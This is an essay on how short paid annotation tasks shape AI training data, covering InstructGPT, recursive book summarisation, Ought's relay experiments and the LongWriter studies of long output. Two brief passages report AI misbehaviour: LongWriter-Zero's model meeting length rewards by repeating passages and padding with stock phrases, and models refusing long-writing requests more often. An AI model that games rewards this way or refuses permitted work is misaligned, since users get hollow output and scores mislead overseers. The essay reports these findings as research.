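# Short paid tasks and scarce long demonstrations in AI training data

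## How paid human data are made and why the tasks are short

A large language model is a computer program that learns from text to produce text, including answers, computer code and now whole pieces of office work. Developers build a model mostly from writing that people did for their own reasons, then refine it with paid human data, meaning text, labels, recordings or graded tasks that companies pay people to produce for training or testing a model. The news site bianet describes a task as a self-contained piece of work in which a contractor evaluates, corrects or generates data. Many of these tasks take minutes.

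Serious work elsewhere seldom resembles these short tasks. A report goes through drafts, a research project runs for months, and a programmer returns days later to undo a decision that had seemed sensible. The paid examples mostly leave out this kind of work, and it is an open question whether that matters. Models might be worse at long work as a result, or do it oddly, but they might also have learned it from some other source. Judging this requires knowing what paid workers contribute at each stage of training.

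### From raw text to a trained assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Paid workers add little at this stage. People wrote the articles, manuals, forum posts and scientific papers in that text without a model in mind. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. The later stages are meant to correct this.

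OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard historical example of those later stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from the pretrained model GPT-3 and used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom they hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations. A demonstration is an example of a person (or another model) doing a task, which a model learns to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained model to reproduce such examples. A contractor would read a prompt, such as a request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for one's career, and write the answer the model should give. The training set held 12,725 prompts with answers. The median answer was only a sentence or two long, at 18 tokens for prompts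 written by contractors and 39 for prompts from customers. The number of prompts overstates the human effort, because early in the project contractors wrote one template instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers then made several training items from it by sampling different examples.

Labellers next provided preference labels, which are judgements of which of two or more responses is better. For each of 33,207 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine outputs, supplying only their order. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a single sitting yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. For every pair, training reduced the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss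 gets smaller as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards attempts that score well. This stage used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels. Each episode ended after the model wrote one reply to a prompt. The reward was the reward model's score for that reply, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model.

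Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A few dozen people writing and ranking mostly short answers had changed the model's behaviour more than a hundredfold difference in size did, which helps explain why nobody hurried to buy longer work.

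The jobs have since multiplied. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) presents the fullest description of them, in Chinese, based on interviews with more than 30 workers. The reporting appears to be Josh Dzieza's, from the feature at The Verge that Longreads recommends. Many of these workers write rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to score a piece of work. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on memos and business plans, for which no automatic test exists. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, from Conversations with Tyler, Foody, a co-founder of the data company Mercor, compares a rubric to the marking scheme that an English professor draws up for an essay. Other workers write the ideal answer to go with the rubric. Others build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or software settings with tasks and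 a scoring method. For example, one team might invent a hundred or more files for a fictional mining company that is considering a move into data centres, and a second team then looks for requests that a model working with those files fails to handle.

### The clock

Buyers and their agents measure this work closely. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software, which a company spokeswoman said keeps them working during billable hours and stops them from handing the job to an AI. Workers quoted by 科技迷M describe a program that logs activity to the second and shows a prompt after a few minutes without typing. They may not be paid for time the program classes as unproductive.

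When each task is timed, an obvious way to save money is to allow less time for it. A communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria had settled into a project for a leading AI laboratory when the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. Workers who exceeded the limit received no pay for that task. The project's workforce tripled in the same period, and Victoria went from billing twenty hours a week to billing a total of three hours in her last two weeks. 科技迷M describes a retail expert whose time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Each task required her to invent a request that the model would fail.

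These are single cases, and the people in them had reason to be aggrieved, but a survey suggests that their complaint is common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Among those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The sample is small and the sponsors are campaigners, so the exact share deserves little weight.

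The retail expert's case also shows that "short" is relative, since three and a half hours is much longer than five minutes. OpenAI has bought expert work that takes hours or even a week. Whatever length tasks start at, there is pressure to make them shorter, and this makes records of working time unreliable. One of Mercor's writers switched off the timer while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he overran, so that his logged times were shorter than the time he worked. The retail expert also switched off her timer, and she asked two chatbots for help. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for similar use of AI. A task logged at twenty minutes may therefore have taken forty minutes of human thought, or none if a chatbot did the work.

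### A thousand hours, spent two ways

Timers explain why a given task shrinks, but a buyer may want small tasks to begin with because the same budget buys more of them. Suppose a developer has money for 1,000 hours of work. At $86 an hour, the average rate Mercor claims to pay (Fortune, 2026), wages come to $86,000. That buys 12,000 five-minute items or 125 eight-hour items.

| | Five-minute items | Eight-hour items |
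|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 12,000 | 125 |
| Wages per item | $7.17 | $688 |
| Share of the purchase in one item | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| Hours lost if each item has a 5% chance of being bad | 50, give or take 2 | 50, give or take 20 |
| Longest stretch of connected work in any item | 5 minutes | 8 hours |

The row on lost hours shows that, at the same failure rate, both purchases lose 50 hours on average, although people often say that short tasks waste less when something goes wrong. The spread is different (the figures after "give or take" are one standard deviation, if items fail independently). A buyer of 12,000 small items can predict almost exactly how many hours will be lost, while a buyer of 125 large ones could lose 90 hours in an unlucky batch.

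The failure rates would probably differ too. An eight-hour task contains 96 stretches of five minutes. If each stretch carries a 1% chance of a serious mistake, about 62% of eight-hour tasks will contain at least one. A competent person notices and repairs many of these mistakes, and those repairs are among the more valuable things a model could learn from a long example.

The advantage of small items is even greater in checking. A reviewer who needs one minute for a five-minute item can check a tenth of the short purchase in 20 hours, and those 1,200 items give a good estimate of the error rate. A tenth of the long purchase is only 12 or 13 items. If 5% of the long items are bad, a sample of 12 will miss them all slightly more than half the time, so the buyer has to read nearly everything, and properly reviewing a financial analysis that took eight hours to produce is skilled work. Reviewers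 will also disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and they were mostly judging short replies.

Variety may be the best reason to keep tasks short, since each of twelve thousand items can cover a different request. Ouyang and colleagues found two signs that variety matters more than volume. When they treated every pair from a ranking as a separate example, the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples and got worse at new ones) within a single pass over the data, because comparisons from one sitting are so similar. And when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, the results were slightly worse than with their own 13,000 or so demonstrations. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of inputs in the public collections. A buyer who accepted these findings would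 pay for new prompts before paying for more depth on existing ones.

However, no decision in the 12,000 items depends on something the worker did three hours earlier. The 125 eight-hour tasks could contain thousands of such decisions, but only if the buyer pays for the trajectory, which is the ordered record of actions, observations and sometimes thoughts from the start of the task to its end. If the worker hands over only the finished report or spreadsheet, the buyer has paid for eight hours of work without getting a record of the steps.

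### What a short task leaves out

A person with five minutes writes one version and submits it, so there are no drafts to keep. The data also lack revisions, such as cutting a paragraph that had seemed essential, because nobody returns to the text after criticism or a night's sleep.

Short paid tasks exclude long projects almost by definition. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who appears in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, once helped a family who were living in a car. She saw the children at school every other day and phoned the mother every three or four days, and after several months the family had stable housing. In the evenings Kozak works for Mercor, on a team that writes prompts about invented cases. One prompt asks the model to compile a pupil's developmental history from interview notes, school records and a medical report.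 A second team reviews the model's answers and a third adds further information. Compiling such a history is a real part of a social worker's job, but the task includes neither the months of phone calls nor the judgement about when to make the next one.

Extended reasoning, the long chain of trying, doubting and checking that precedes a good answer, also goes unrecorded. Developers now buy something similar. Some of the workers in the account by 科技迷M write "reasoning traces", in which they explain each step towards their ideal answer in the manner of a chatbot talking to itself. But the writer composes such a trace for a reader, with the answer already in mind, and tends to leave out the wrong turns.

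Task duration is the time a person spends, or may spend, on one paid unit of work. Text length is a poor measure of it, since a two-line proof can take a week and a fast typist can fill several pages in an hour. An audio worker described by 科技迷M plays clips of about one minute at a tenth of normal speed and marks when each speaker starts and stops, so one hearing takes ten minutes and produces only a few numbers. In the InstructGPT data, the median prompt by a contractor was 324 tokens long and the median answer was 18, so there was far more to read than to write.

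The number of conversational turns a label covers is also distinct from how long the labelling takes. Some of InstructGPT's prompts contained a whole chat up to that point, but labellers ranked only the next reply, and the reward did not depend on what the user did afterwards. A worker could spend an hour on such a ranking and still cover only one turn, or rate a thirty-turn conversation in two minutes.

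### Ten minutes against a thousand days

None of this settles whether short examples are a handicap. In 2019, participants in an online discussion about AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend) tried to state the problem precisely. They imagined a model that learns to give the answers a person would give after ten minutes of thought, and asked how much further it would have to go to match a person who had thought for 1,000 days. One participant asked for the smallest x for which learning to imitate people who have thought for x minutes is no easier than learning to imitate people who have thought for 1,000 days.

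If the hard part is imitating a person who thinks for about ten minutes, a developer who can already do that would gain little from longer examples, but if it is imitating someone who thinks for closer to a month, short examples teach an easier skill.

The argument for a small x is based on simulation. Suppose part of the model represents the state of a person's mind and updates it one step at a time. Simulating a thousand days takes 144,000 times as many steps as simulating ten minutes, but each step is of the same kind. Similarly, a learner who has understood long multiplication by practicing on small numbers can apply the procedure to large ones.

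Another participant objected that a mind that runs for longer enters states it never reaches in the first ten minutes. A model will handle those states only if its training included some of them or if it has learned rules that hold everywhere, and many learned approximations have no such rules. For example, a method that can only average the values it has already seen will fit a curve like x³ well inside the range of the data and fail outside it. The disagreement is about whether long thought consists of the same steps as short thought. Some of it surely does, such as checking one column of figures after another, but other steps arise only after long work, such as deciding whether to throw away three weeks of it.

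The participant who proposed the threshold added that ten-minute examples from paid workers would make up a tiny fraction of what the model learned from. Most of the training would consist of predicting text that people had already written, and some of that text is the outcome of very long thought, such as a paper by someone who spent a year on one problem. Short paid tasks therefore do not mean that the model has been trained only on short thinking. However, such a paper largely records the outcome and leaves out steps such as an abandoned proof, so pretraining supplies far more finished products of long work than records of how the work was done.

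The question also assumes that the model learns by imitation. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a demonstration of the long thought, only a way to score the result, and DeepSeek-R1 later developed long reasoning that no annotator had written. A developer who stays with human examples could instead split a long job into many ten-minute pieces and chain them together, with each worker or each run of the model doing one piece. This option came up in the same discussion, where the objection was that such a chain might have very different properties from one person who thinks for 1,000 days.

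## OpenAI's book summaries, a long job split into short tasks

OpenAI tried something close to this chaining on whole books, mostly novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise books averaging more than 100,000 words, using labels from people who had not read the books through. Training on human preferences had already improved summaries of short posts and articles, as OpenAI explained when it announced the project, but judging a summary of a whole book requires reading the book first. The researchers, who worked on alignment, mainly wanted to know how people could supervise work that is too long or too hard to check directly. Books were a convenient test because a person can still read one in a couple of days and judge the summary.

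### From passages to a whole book

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, so it could not read a whole novel at once. A fixed program therefore cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where possible. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, the model summarised the result, and the process repeated until a single summary covered the book. An average book produced about 200 passages and 20 second-level summaries, and most books needed four levels. For continuity, the model's input also included as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit.

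Every task in this tree is to write a short summary of, at most, a few pages of text. Labellers could therefore write demonstrations and compare pairs of model summaries at any level. Above the bottom level, they worked from model-written summaries, because paying people to write all the lower summaries would have cost too much. Wu and colleagues trained the model on these labels in the same three stages that OpenAI used for InstructGPT a few months later. The reward for each summary depended on that summary alone, so a passage summary earned nothing extra for keeping a small clue that turned out to matter three hundred pages later.

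Training began with the passages at the start of each book, then added the first task at the second level, and expanded to the rest of the tree only once the early summaries looked reasonable. Starting at a higher level would have wasted labellers' time on summaries of bad summaries.

### Minutes per label, half a day per book

A labeller took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and four more to summarise it. Comparisons were quicker, averaging 1.8 minutes each including reading time, and labellers usually made three per passage. Across all levels, a demonstration or a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes.

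Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took at least another hour. Wu and colleagues estimated that the two together took over 50 times as long as a single short task. In the time labellers would need for 100,000 short demonstrations and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

The researchers tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two labellers read each book and wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. At 13 hours per reader for each book, this took more than 1,000 hours. The researchers therefore still had to pay for long tasks to find out whether training on short ones had worked.

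It had partly succeeded. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and slightly more than 15% scored 5. Labellers sometimes gave human summaries the same scores, but on average the human summaries were much better.

One finding supports the view that short examples can teach a longer skill. A model trained only on the opening of each book (10 to 13 passages and one summary of their summaries) did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree, even though it had not practised on later chapters or the upper levels. This doesn't show that upper-level labels are useless in general. The ones in this study were noisier, because labellers agreed less with one another when the summaries they were working from were incoherent. The last full-tree model also did worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why or rule out a bug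 in the training code.

### What got lost on the way up

Labellers rated the full-book summaries well below the summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulating errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. Labellers at higher levels could not catch the error because they were instructed to judge a summary only against the text directly below it. A labeller at the next level might well have marked a summary down for leaving the proposal out.

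Omissions accumulate as well. If each of four levels has an 80% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail reaches the final summary only 41% of the time. Some details also look unimportant until the end. In a detective story, a clue in chapter two may be dropped from the summaries before the last chapter reveals its meaning. Wu and colleagues also describe a slow build-up of love or resentment, where each sign is too slight to be included in any chapter's summary.

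The labellers most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with one another's actions. It also handled flashbacks badly, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency. The model did better on non-fiction. When the 40 books were ranked by the ratings of the model's summaries, the six non-fiction books came 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th. Perhaps chapters depend on one another less in a history than in a novel, though six books is a small sample.

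It is hard to know how much of this the splitting caused, because GPT-3 was also poor at reading comprehension by today's standards. The obvious comparison would be a model trained to summarise whole books in one piece, but Wu and colleagues did not build one because they thought it was probably infeasible with simple methods.

### Ten minutes each

Some earlier experiments avoid this difficulty because people did all the work. Ought (2018), a research organisation interested in whether people can do hard thinking through small, separate contributions, ran a series called Relay. Each participant spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematics and programming problems, and then left notes and code for the next person. One puzzle in the collection is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes. Participants had a shared document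 and a programming tool in the browser, and could organise the work however they liked.

By the end of 2018, 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems. They solved four, but each problem had only seven turns on average, or about 70 minutes, and 15 had fewer than five. A capable person working alone might need several hours for a puzzle like the one about cubes. Ought noted that some participants could not have solved the problems under any conditions, and that strangers sometimes introduced bugs which the next person had no reason to suspect. According to a later account, relay teams could solve some problems, but less efficiently than one person alone. The organiser said it was unclear whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software explained the failures.

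The players' experience is more informative than the score. One recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes using the whole ten minutes to read. The same player made the most progress when the notes described a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that in ten minutes without understanding the larger puzzle.

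In a parallel set of experiments, small groups broke reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, into trees of smaller questions. Most sessions allowed 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. Ought came to think that the frantic pace made the problem unnecessarily hard, and that it would be better to limit how much text each person could read and write.

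Ought (2020) then tried splitting up the checking of work, which is closer to what a buyer of training data needs. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with quotations and intermediate claims. A second expert picked quotations to rebut it. Judges who had not read the review assessed each step of the argument on its own, and a claim passed only if every step seemed likely to hold. When the cut-off was tuned afterwards to keep false claims out, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. With another plausible cut-off, only 60% of the claims it accepted were true.

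One false claim the judges accepted was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review, and the second expert could not find a short quotation to correct the judges. This failure is similar to the one involving the proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, but here people made all the judgements, so a weak model can't be the whole explanation.

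### Which kinds of work come apart

Defenders of splitting point out that whole economies depend on it, since nobody builds a car alone. Critics accept this but reply that the engineer who designs the brakes may spend months on them and knows they are for a car. A group can always match an individual by letting one member do everything, so the dispute is over whether it can still do so when nobody does a large share of the work. Defenders answer that a few volunteers working for an hour were never a fair test, because the plan was to use enormous numbers of cheap model runs and reuse strategies that had worked before. This defence seems reasonable, but it leaves the research programme with little evidence in its favour.

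The experiments suggest that a piece of work is easy to hand over when someone can state it briefly and someone can check the result without knowing the rest of the job. The test for prime numbers and adding up a column of figures both meet these conditions, while judging the tone of a long review meets neither.

Revising a plan is harder still. An analyst who spends a month on a company's sales figures might discover in the fourth week that one shop has been recording refunds as sales. She remembers which of her conclusions relied on that shop, and perhaps an idea she dropped in the first week because the shop's numbers seemed to contradict it. A newcomer with ten minutes has only her notes. They would need to give the reasons for every decision, including reasons that seemed too obvious to write down, and the newcomer would need time to read them.

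The book-summarising tree could not make such a revision, because information moved only forwards and upwards. A more flexible system could let the model working on chapter ten send a question about a character to a model that had processed chapter one. Wu and colleagues describe a general version of this, in which a model learns both to break a task into questions and to answer them. They trained a model only to answer the questions and used a fixed program to divide the task. Their labels therefore contain no examples of a person deciding how to divide a long job or changing the plan halfway through, and more labels of the same kind would not have added any.

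Today's models can take in a novel at once, so they largely no longer need it split up, but labellers still do because reading the whole book takes them 12 hours. Later researchers have also used splitting to produce training material. The LongWriter project had a model write long texts piece by piece to serve as training examples, and others have trained models on short problems chained into longer ones. In both cases the trained model does the whole job in one run. Wu and colleagues did not train a single model to go straight from the book to the summary, and left that to future work.

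## The LongWriter experiments on how long a model will write

By 2024 many models could take in 100,000 tokens at once, about the length of a novel, but their answers rarely went past 2,000 words, whatever length the user asked for. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traced this limit to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. The study is the most direct evidence that short training examples can limit a model. However, the limit it found was on the length of the model's text, and nobody measured how long a person had worked on any of the examples.

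### The ceiling at 2,000 words

The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, wrote eight requests, such as one for an article on the history of the Roman Empire, and asked for each at six lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words (characters for Chinese). All eight models they tested wrote at most about 2,000 words. When asked for more than 10,000 words, the models refused more often, so the average answer got shorter. Users did run into this limit, since more than 1% of prompts in a public log of ChatGPT conversations explicitly asked for over 2,000 words.

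Part of the limit came from the caps that companies then placed on a single answer, rather than from training. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) listed these caps in a fuller version of *LongWriter*, published at the conference ICLR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were capped at 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so they could not write a 10,000-word article in one answer. Most models stopped well short of their caps anyway. GPT-4o mini had a cap four times as high and still averaged only 1,631 words on requests that averaged 8,000 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be an exception, since its median answer to those requests was 2,881 words.

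### Changing the longest example

To find the cause, the researchers took GLM-4-9B, a pretrained model with 9 billion parameters, and 180,000 chat examples from the fine-tuning data for Zhipu's GLM-4. They made three training sets by discarding examples with answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, respectively. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set and asked the copies for texts of 500 to 4,000 words.

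| Longest answer allowed in training | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The training sets in the last two rows are almost the same size. They differ by roughly 3,400 examples with answers of 1,000 to 2,000 words, and adding these doubled the longest output. GLM-4-9B had already seen much longer documents in pretraining, but fine-tuning had apparently taught it where an answer normally ends.

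The experiment used only one pretrained model. Discarding a long answer also discarded its request, so the copies saw fewer requests for long text as well as fewer long texts. Even so, the jump between the last two rows is hard to explain by anything except those few thousand examples.

### AgentWrite

To train a model to write longer texts, Bai and colleagues needed long example answers, but no model produced them in a single response. They built AgentWrite, which gets a long text from GPT-4o through a series of short requests. GPT-4o first turns the user's request into an outline that gives each paragraph a main point and a word count. The counts must be between 200 and 1,000 words, because shorter paragraphs made the text choppy and GPT-4o tended to fall short of the word count on longer ones. GPT-4o then writes the paragraphs one at a time, working each time from the original request,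 the whole outline and everything written so far. A program then joins the paragraphs.

Unlike OpenAI's book-summarising system, AgentWrite has the model plan how to divide the work and shows it all the earlier text. When GPT-4o instead wrote the paragraphs in parallel, without seeing the others, its coherence score fell from 93.3 to 88.5 out of 100. Like OpenAI's system, though, AgentWrite has no revision step, so it cannot go back to fix a contradiction between paragraphs three and twelve.

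With AgentWrite, GPT-4o could produce about 20,000 words. The researchers ran AgentWrite on 6,000 real requests for long texts, half from Zhipu's fine-tuning data and half from the ChatGPT log. The answers in the resulting dataset, LongWriter-6k, run from 2,000 to 32,000 words, though fewer than 100 reach 20,000. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on LongWriter-6k mixed with the 180,000 chat examples.

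The researchers also changed how training weighted the examples. If the loss is averaged within each example, a word in a 10,000-word answer counts a hundredth as much as a word in a 100-word answer. This weighting made the models worse at long writing, so the researchers averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch instead. For one version they added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

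### Scores before and after

The main test was a set of 120 writing requests, each with a stated length. If a user asks for l words and the model writes l′, the length score is 100 × max(0, 1 − (l/l′ − 1)/2) for an answer that is too short, and 100 × max(0, 1 − (l′/l − 1)/3) for one that is too long. A model that writes 3,000 words when asked for 6,000 scores 50, and one that writes 2,000 scores 0. GPT-4o rated quality separately, with instructions to ignore length. Its ratings correlated moderately with human ratings (0.51), about as well as the human ratings correlated with each other (0.55).

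All the models in this table started from GLM-4-9B.

| Fine-tuning | Length score, all requests | Quality score, all requests | Length score, requests for 4,000 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat examples only | 48.1 | 77.1 | 0 |
| Zhipu's own released chat model | 51.0 | 85.5 | 0.2 |
| General examples and LongWriter-6k | 78.6 | 82.3 | 80.3 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 82.6 | 85.4 | 90.3 |
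| General examples and 6,000 long texts from pretraining data | 44.8 | 70.0 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues consider Zhipu's chat model and the DPO version the fairest pair to compare, because their training differed only in the added long-writing data. On the longest requests, average output rose from 1,156 words to 8,598. The overall quality score hardly changed, although breadth and depth improved from 65.4 to 72.7 and coherence fell from 90.6 to 87.5. Academic writing improved, but the quality score for creative writing fell from 82.6 to 76.1. The researchers suspect that writing one paragraph at a time breaks up a narrative. They had also noticed that AgentWrite's texts sounded mechanical, often ending almost every paragraph with a summary or a look ahead. The training examples therefore seem to have affected the way the model wrote as well as the length of its output.

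In the last row of the table, the long examples were existing texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data, each paired with a request that a model had invented for it. Training on them did not make the model write longer answers. Bai and colleagues attribute this to messy web pages and invented requests that did not resemble real ones. Whatever the reason, a model can train on very long answers and still write short ones, so the longest example in the data cannot be the only thing that limits how long its answers are.

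### The same gain from 666 examples

A model probably also needs to learn which requests call for a long answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs*, found that LongWriter-6k was poor training data for this. About 71% of its requests stated no length, and some of the others had answers of the wrong length. One user asked for a 50,000-word romance about vampires and werewolves, and the answer was only 16,199 words long.

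The Alibaba team kept only the 666 examples that stated a length and came close to it. They fine-tuned existing chat models on these plus about 13,000 general examples. Zhipu's chat model averaged 79.9 for length and quality, against 80.5 for the version of LongWriter without DPO. It was trained on less than 4% as many examples, counting repeats. Some of that reduction comes from starting with a chat model, which had already been through general fine-tuning.

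Their results with another chat model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, are a fairer test of the filtering. Training on all of LongWriter-6k with 180,000 general examples raised the model's length score from 49 to 65. Training on the 666 examples alone raised it to 70 and did less damage to quality.

### A limit on length or a limit on ability

A model might stop at 2,000 words because it has learned to stop there, or because it lacks the ability to write anything worthwhile after that point. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that the ceiling was mostly a learned limit on length, since a few hundred examples can hardly teach a model much about Roman history or plotting a novel.

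Another way to tell the two apart is to prevent the model from stopping. A model ends an answer by producing a special end token. Bai and colleagues blocked this token in Zhipu's chat model until the answer reached the requested length. The model repeated itself or produced strings of the same words or even emojis, which suggests that it lacked the ability to write a longer answer.

However, He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, got a very different result from the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They too blocked the end token, but they also made the next section's heading much more likely whenever a section reached its target length. Asked for 100 sections totaling 20,000 words, the model had been writing 445 words on average. With these changes it wrote 15,651, without further training, and the quality score for its stories stayed the same. The program did part of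 the planning by supplying the headings, but with that help the model could fill a long outline.

These results don't make a case for paying people to work longer, because developers can get longer answers without doing so. The controlled experiment limited answers by word count, not by working time. GPT-4o wrote all 6,000 of the long answers that removed the ceiling on output length. The trained model writes 10,000 tokens in about 55 seconds on one high-end processor, while most people would need days to write that much.

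The experiments leave open whether a model could learn something else from long human work. LongWriter-6k contains only finished texts, whereas records of people drafting and revising would also show their changes of mind. Bai and colleagues did include one earlier step by putting AgentWrite's outline before each answer. The length score rose slightly, to 80.9, and the quality score slipped to 81.8. But a model can learn little about how people change their plans from an outline that the writer follows to the end.

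### Rewarding long answers

Reinforcement learning can do without the long examples altogether. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, started from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B and had it attempt real writing requests, several times each. Training pushed the model towards the attempts that scored above the average for their group. The score combined three rewards:

- **Length.** Another model estimated a suitable range for each request. An answer within the range earned 1, and an answer half as long as the minimum earned 0.5.
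- **Writing quality.** A reward model scored the text.
- **Format.** The answer had to follow a set layout, and repetition cost points.

The researchers describe the method as free of annotated data, but people labelled the preferences used to train the writing reward model. The method still relied on human judgement, although nobody had to write a long answer.

They compared this with supervised fine-tuning of the same model on LongWriter-6k and other chat data. Another model judged the answers, and the results were expressed as Elo ratings, which summarise how often a model's answers beat those of other models. Supervised fine-tuning reached 964. Reinforcement learning reached 1,221 when the model wrote out a plan before its answer, but only 668 without that step.

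Continuing pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from novels and non-fiction books, before the reinforcement learning also raised the rating from 1,221 to 1,447. With supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, the same books added only 7 points. This is some evidence that the products of long human work are useful for long writing, though the researchers used existing books rather than commissioning new ones.

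The rewards also led the model to open stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", insert impressive words that added nothing, and reach the required length by repeating passages with small changes. Wu, Bai and colleagues reduced these habits with stricter checks but could not eliminate them.

### Longer stories from newer models

The 2,000-word ceiling no longer holds for the best commercial models. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They then had o4-mini search each story for contradictions, such as a character whose name changes, and quote the conflicting passages.

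| Model | Average words | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.67 |

GPT-5's rate is about one contradiction in 90,000 words, so low that the checker probably missed some. A story can also be free of contradictions and still be badly paced or dull. Even so, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about seven times as much as GPT-4o, with fewer contradictions per word. Li and colleagues examined how contradictions increased with length in two models, and found that they rose roughly in proportion. If those models had become less consistent as their stories went on, contradictions should have risen faster than length.

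These models came out in 2025 and already have successors. The test doesn't reveal how their developers lengthened the answers. They might have used long examples, reinforcement learning or both.

Smaller open models have improved less. *LARFT* (2026), which presents a method for training models to follow length instructions, limited one of its tests to targets under 4,000 words because its starting models could not write more.

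LongWriter's training taught a model to write more but did little to help it hit a particular length. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for texts of exact lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words. The LongWriter model built on GLM-4-9B scored 37.4 out of 100, compared with 35.2 for Zhipu's chat model. When the request was for "at least" a certain length, it scored 86.8 against 68.3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did best on exact lengths, with 75.4. Zhang and colleagues think reasoning models do better partly because they can adjust the length while working out the answer.

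At still greater lengths, ability may become the main limit. He and colleagues asked for up to 500 sections, or about 100,000 words, and sent each request five times. Every unmodified model failed once the request exceeded 50 sections, either stopping early or jumping from the first few sections to the last. LongWriter's Llama version averaged 6,320 words on the 20,000-word task, but its length varied widely between attempts and much of the text was repetition. In the longest task, 100 of the 500 sections had special instructions, such as a theme or a keyword to include, and no model delivered more than 40 of those sections correctly. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

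## DeepSeek-R1 and long reasoning that no annotator wrote

A method much like LongWriter-Zero's had already succeeded in mathematics. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. It also described R1-Zero, an experimental version trained without any human examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, is directly relevant to whether a developer has to pay people to write long reasoning.

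### Worked solutions and step labels

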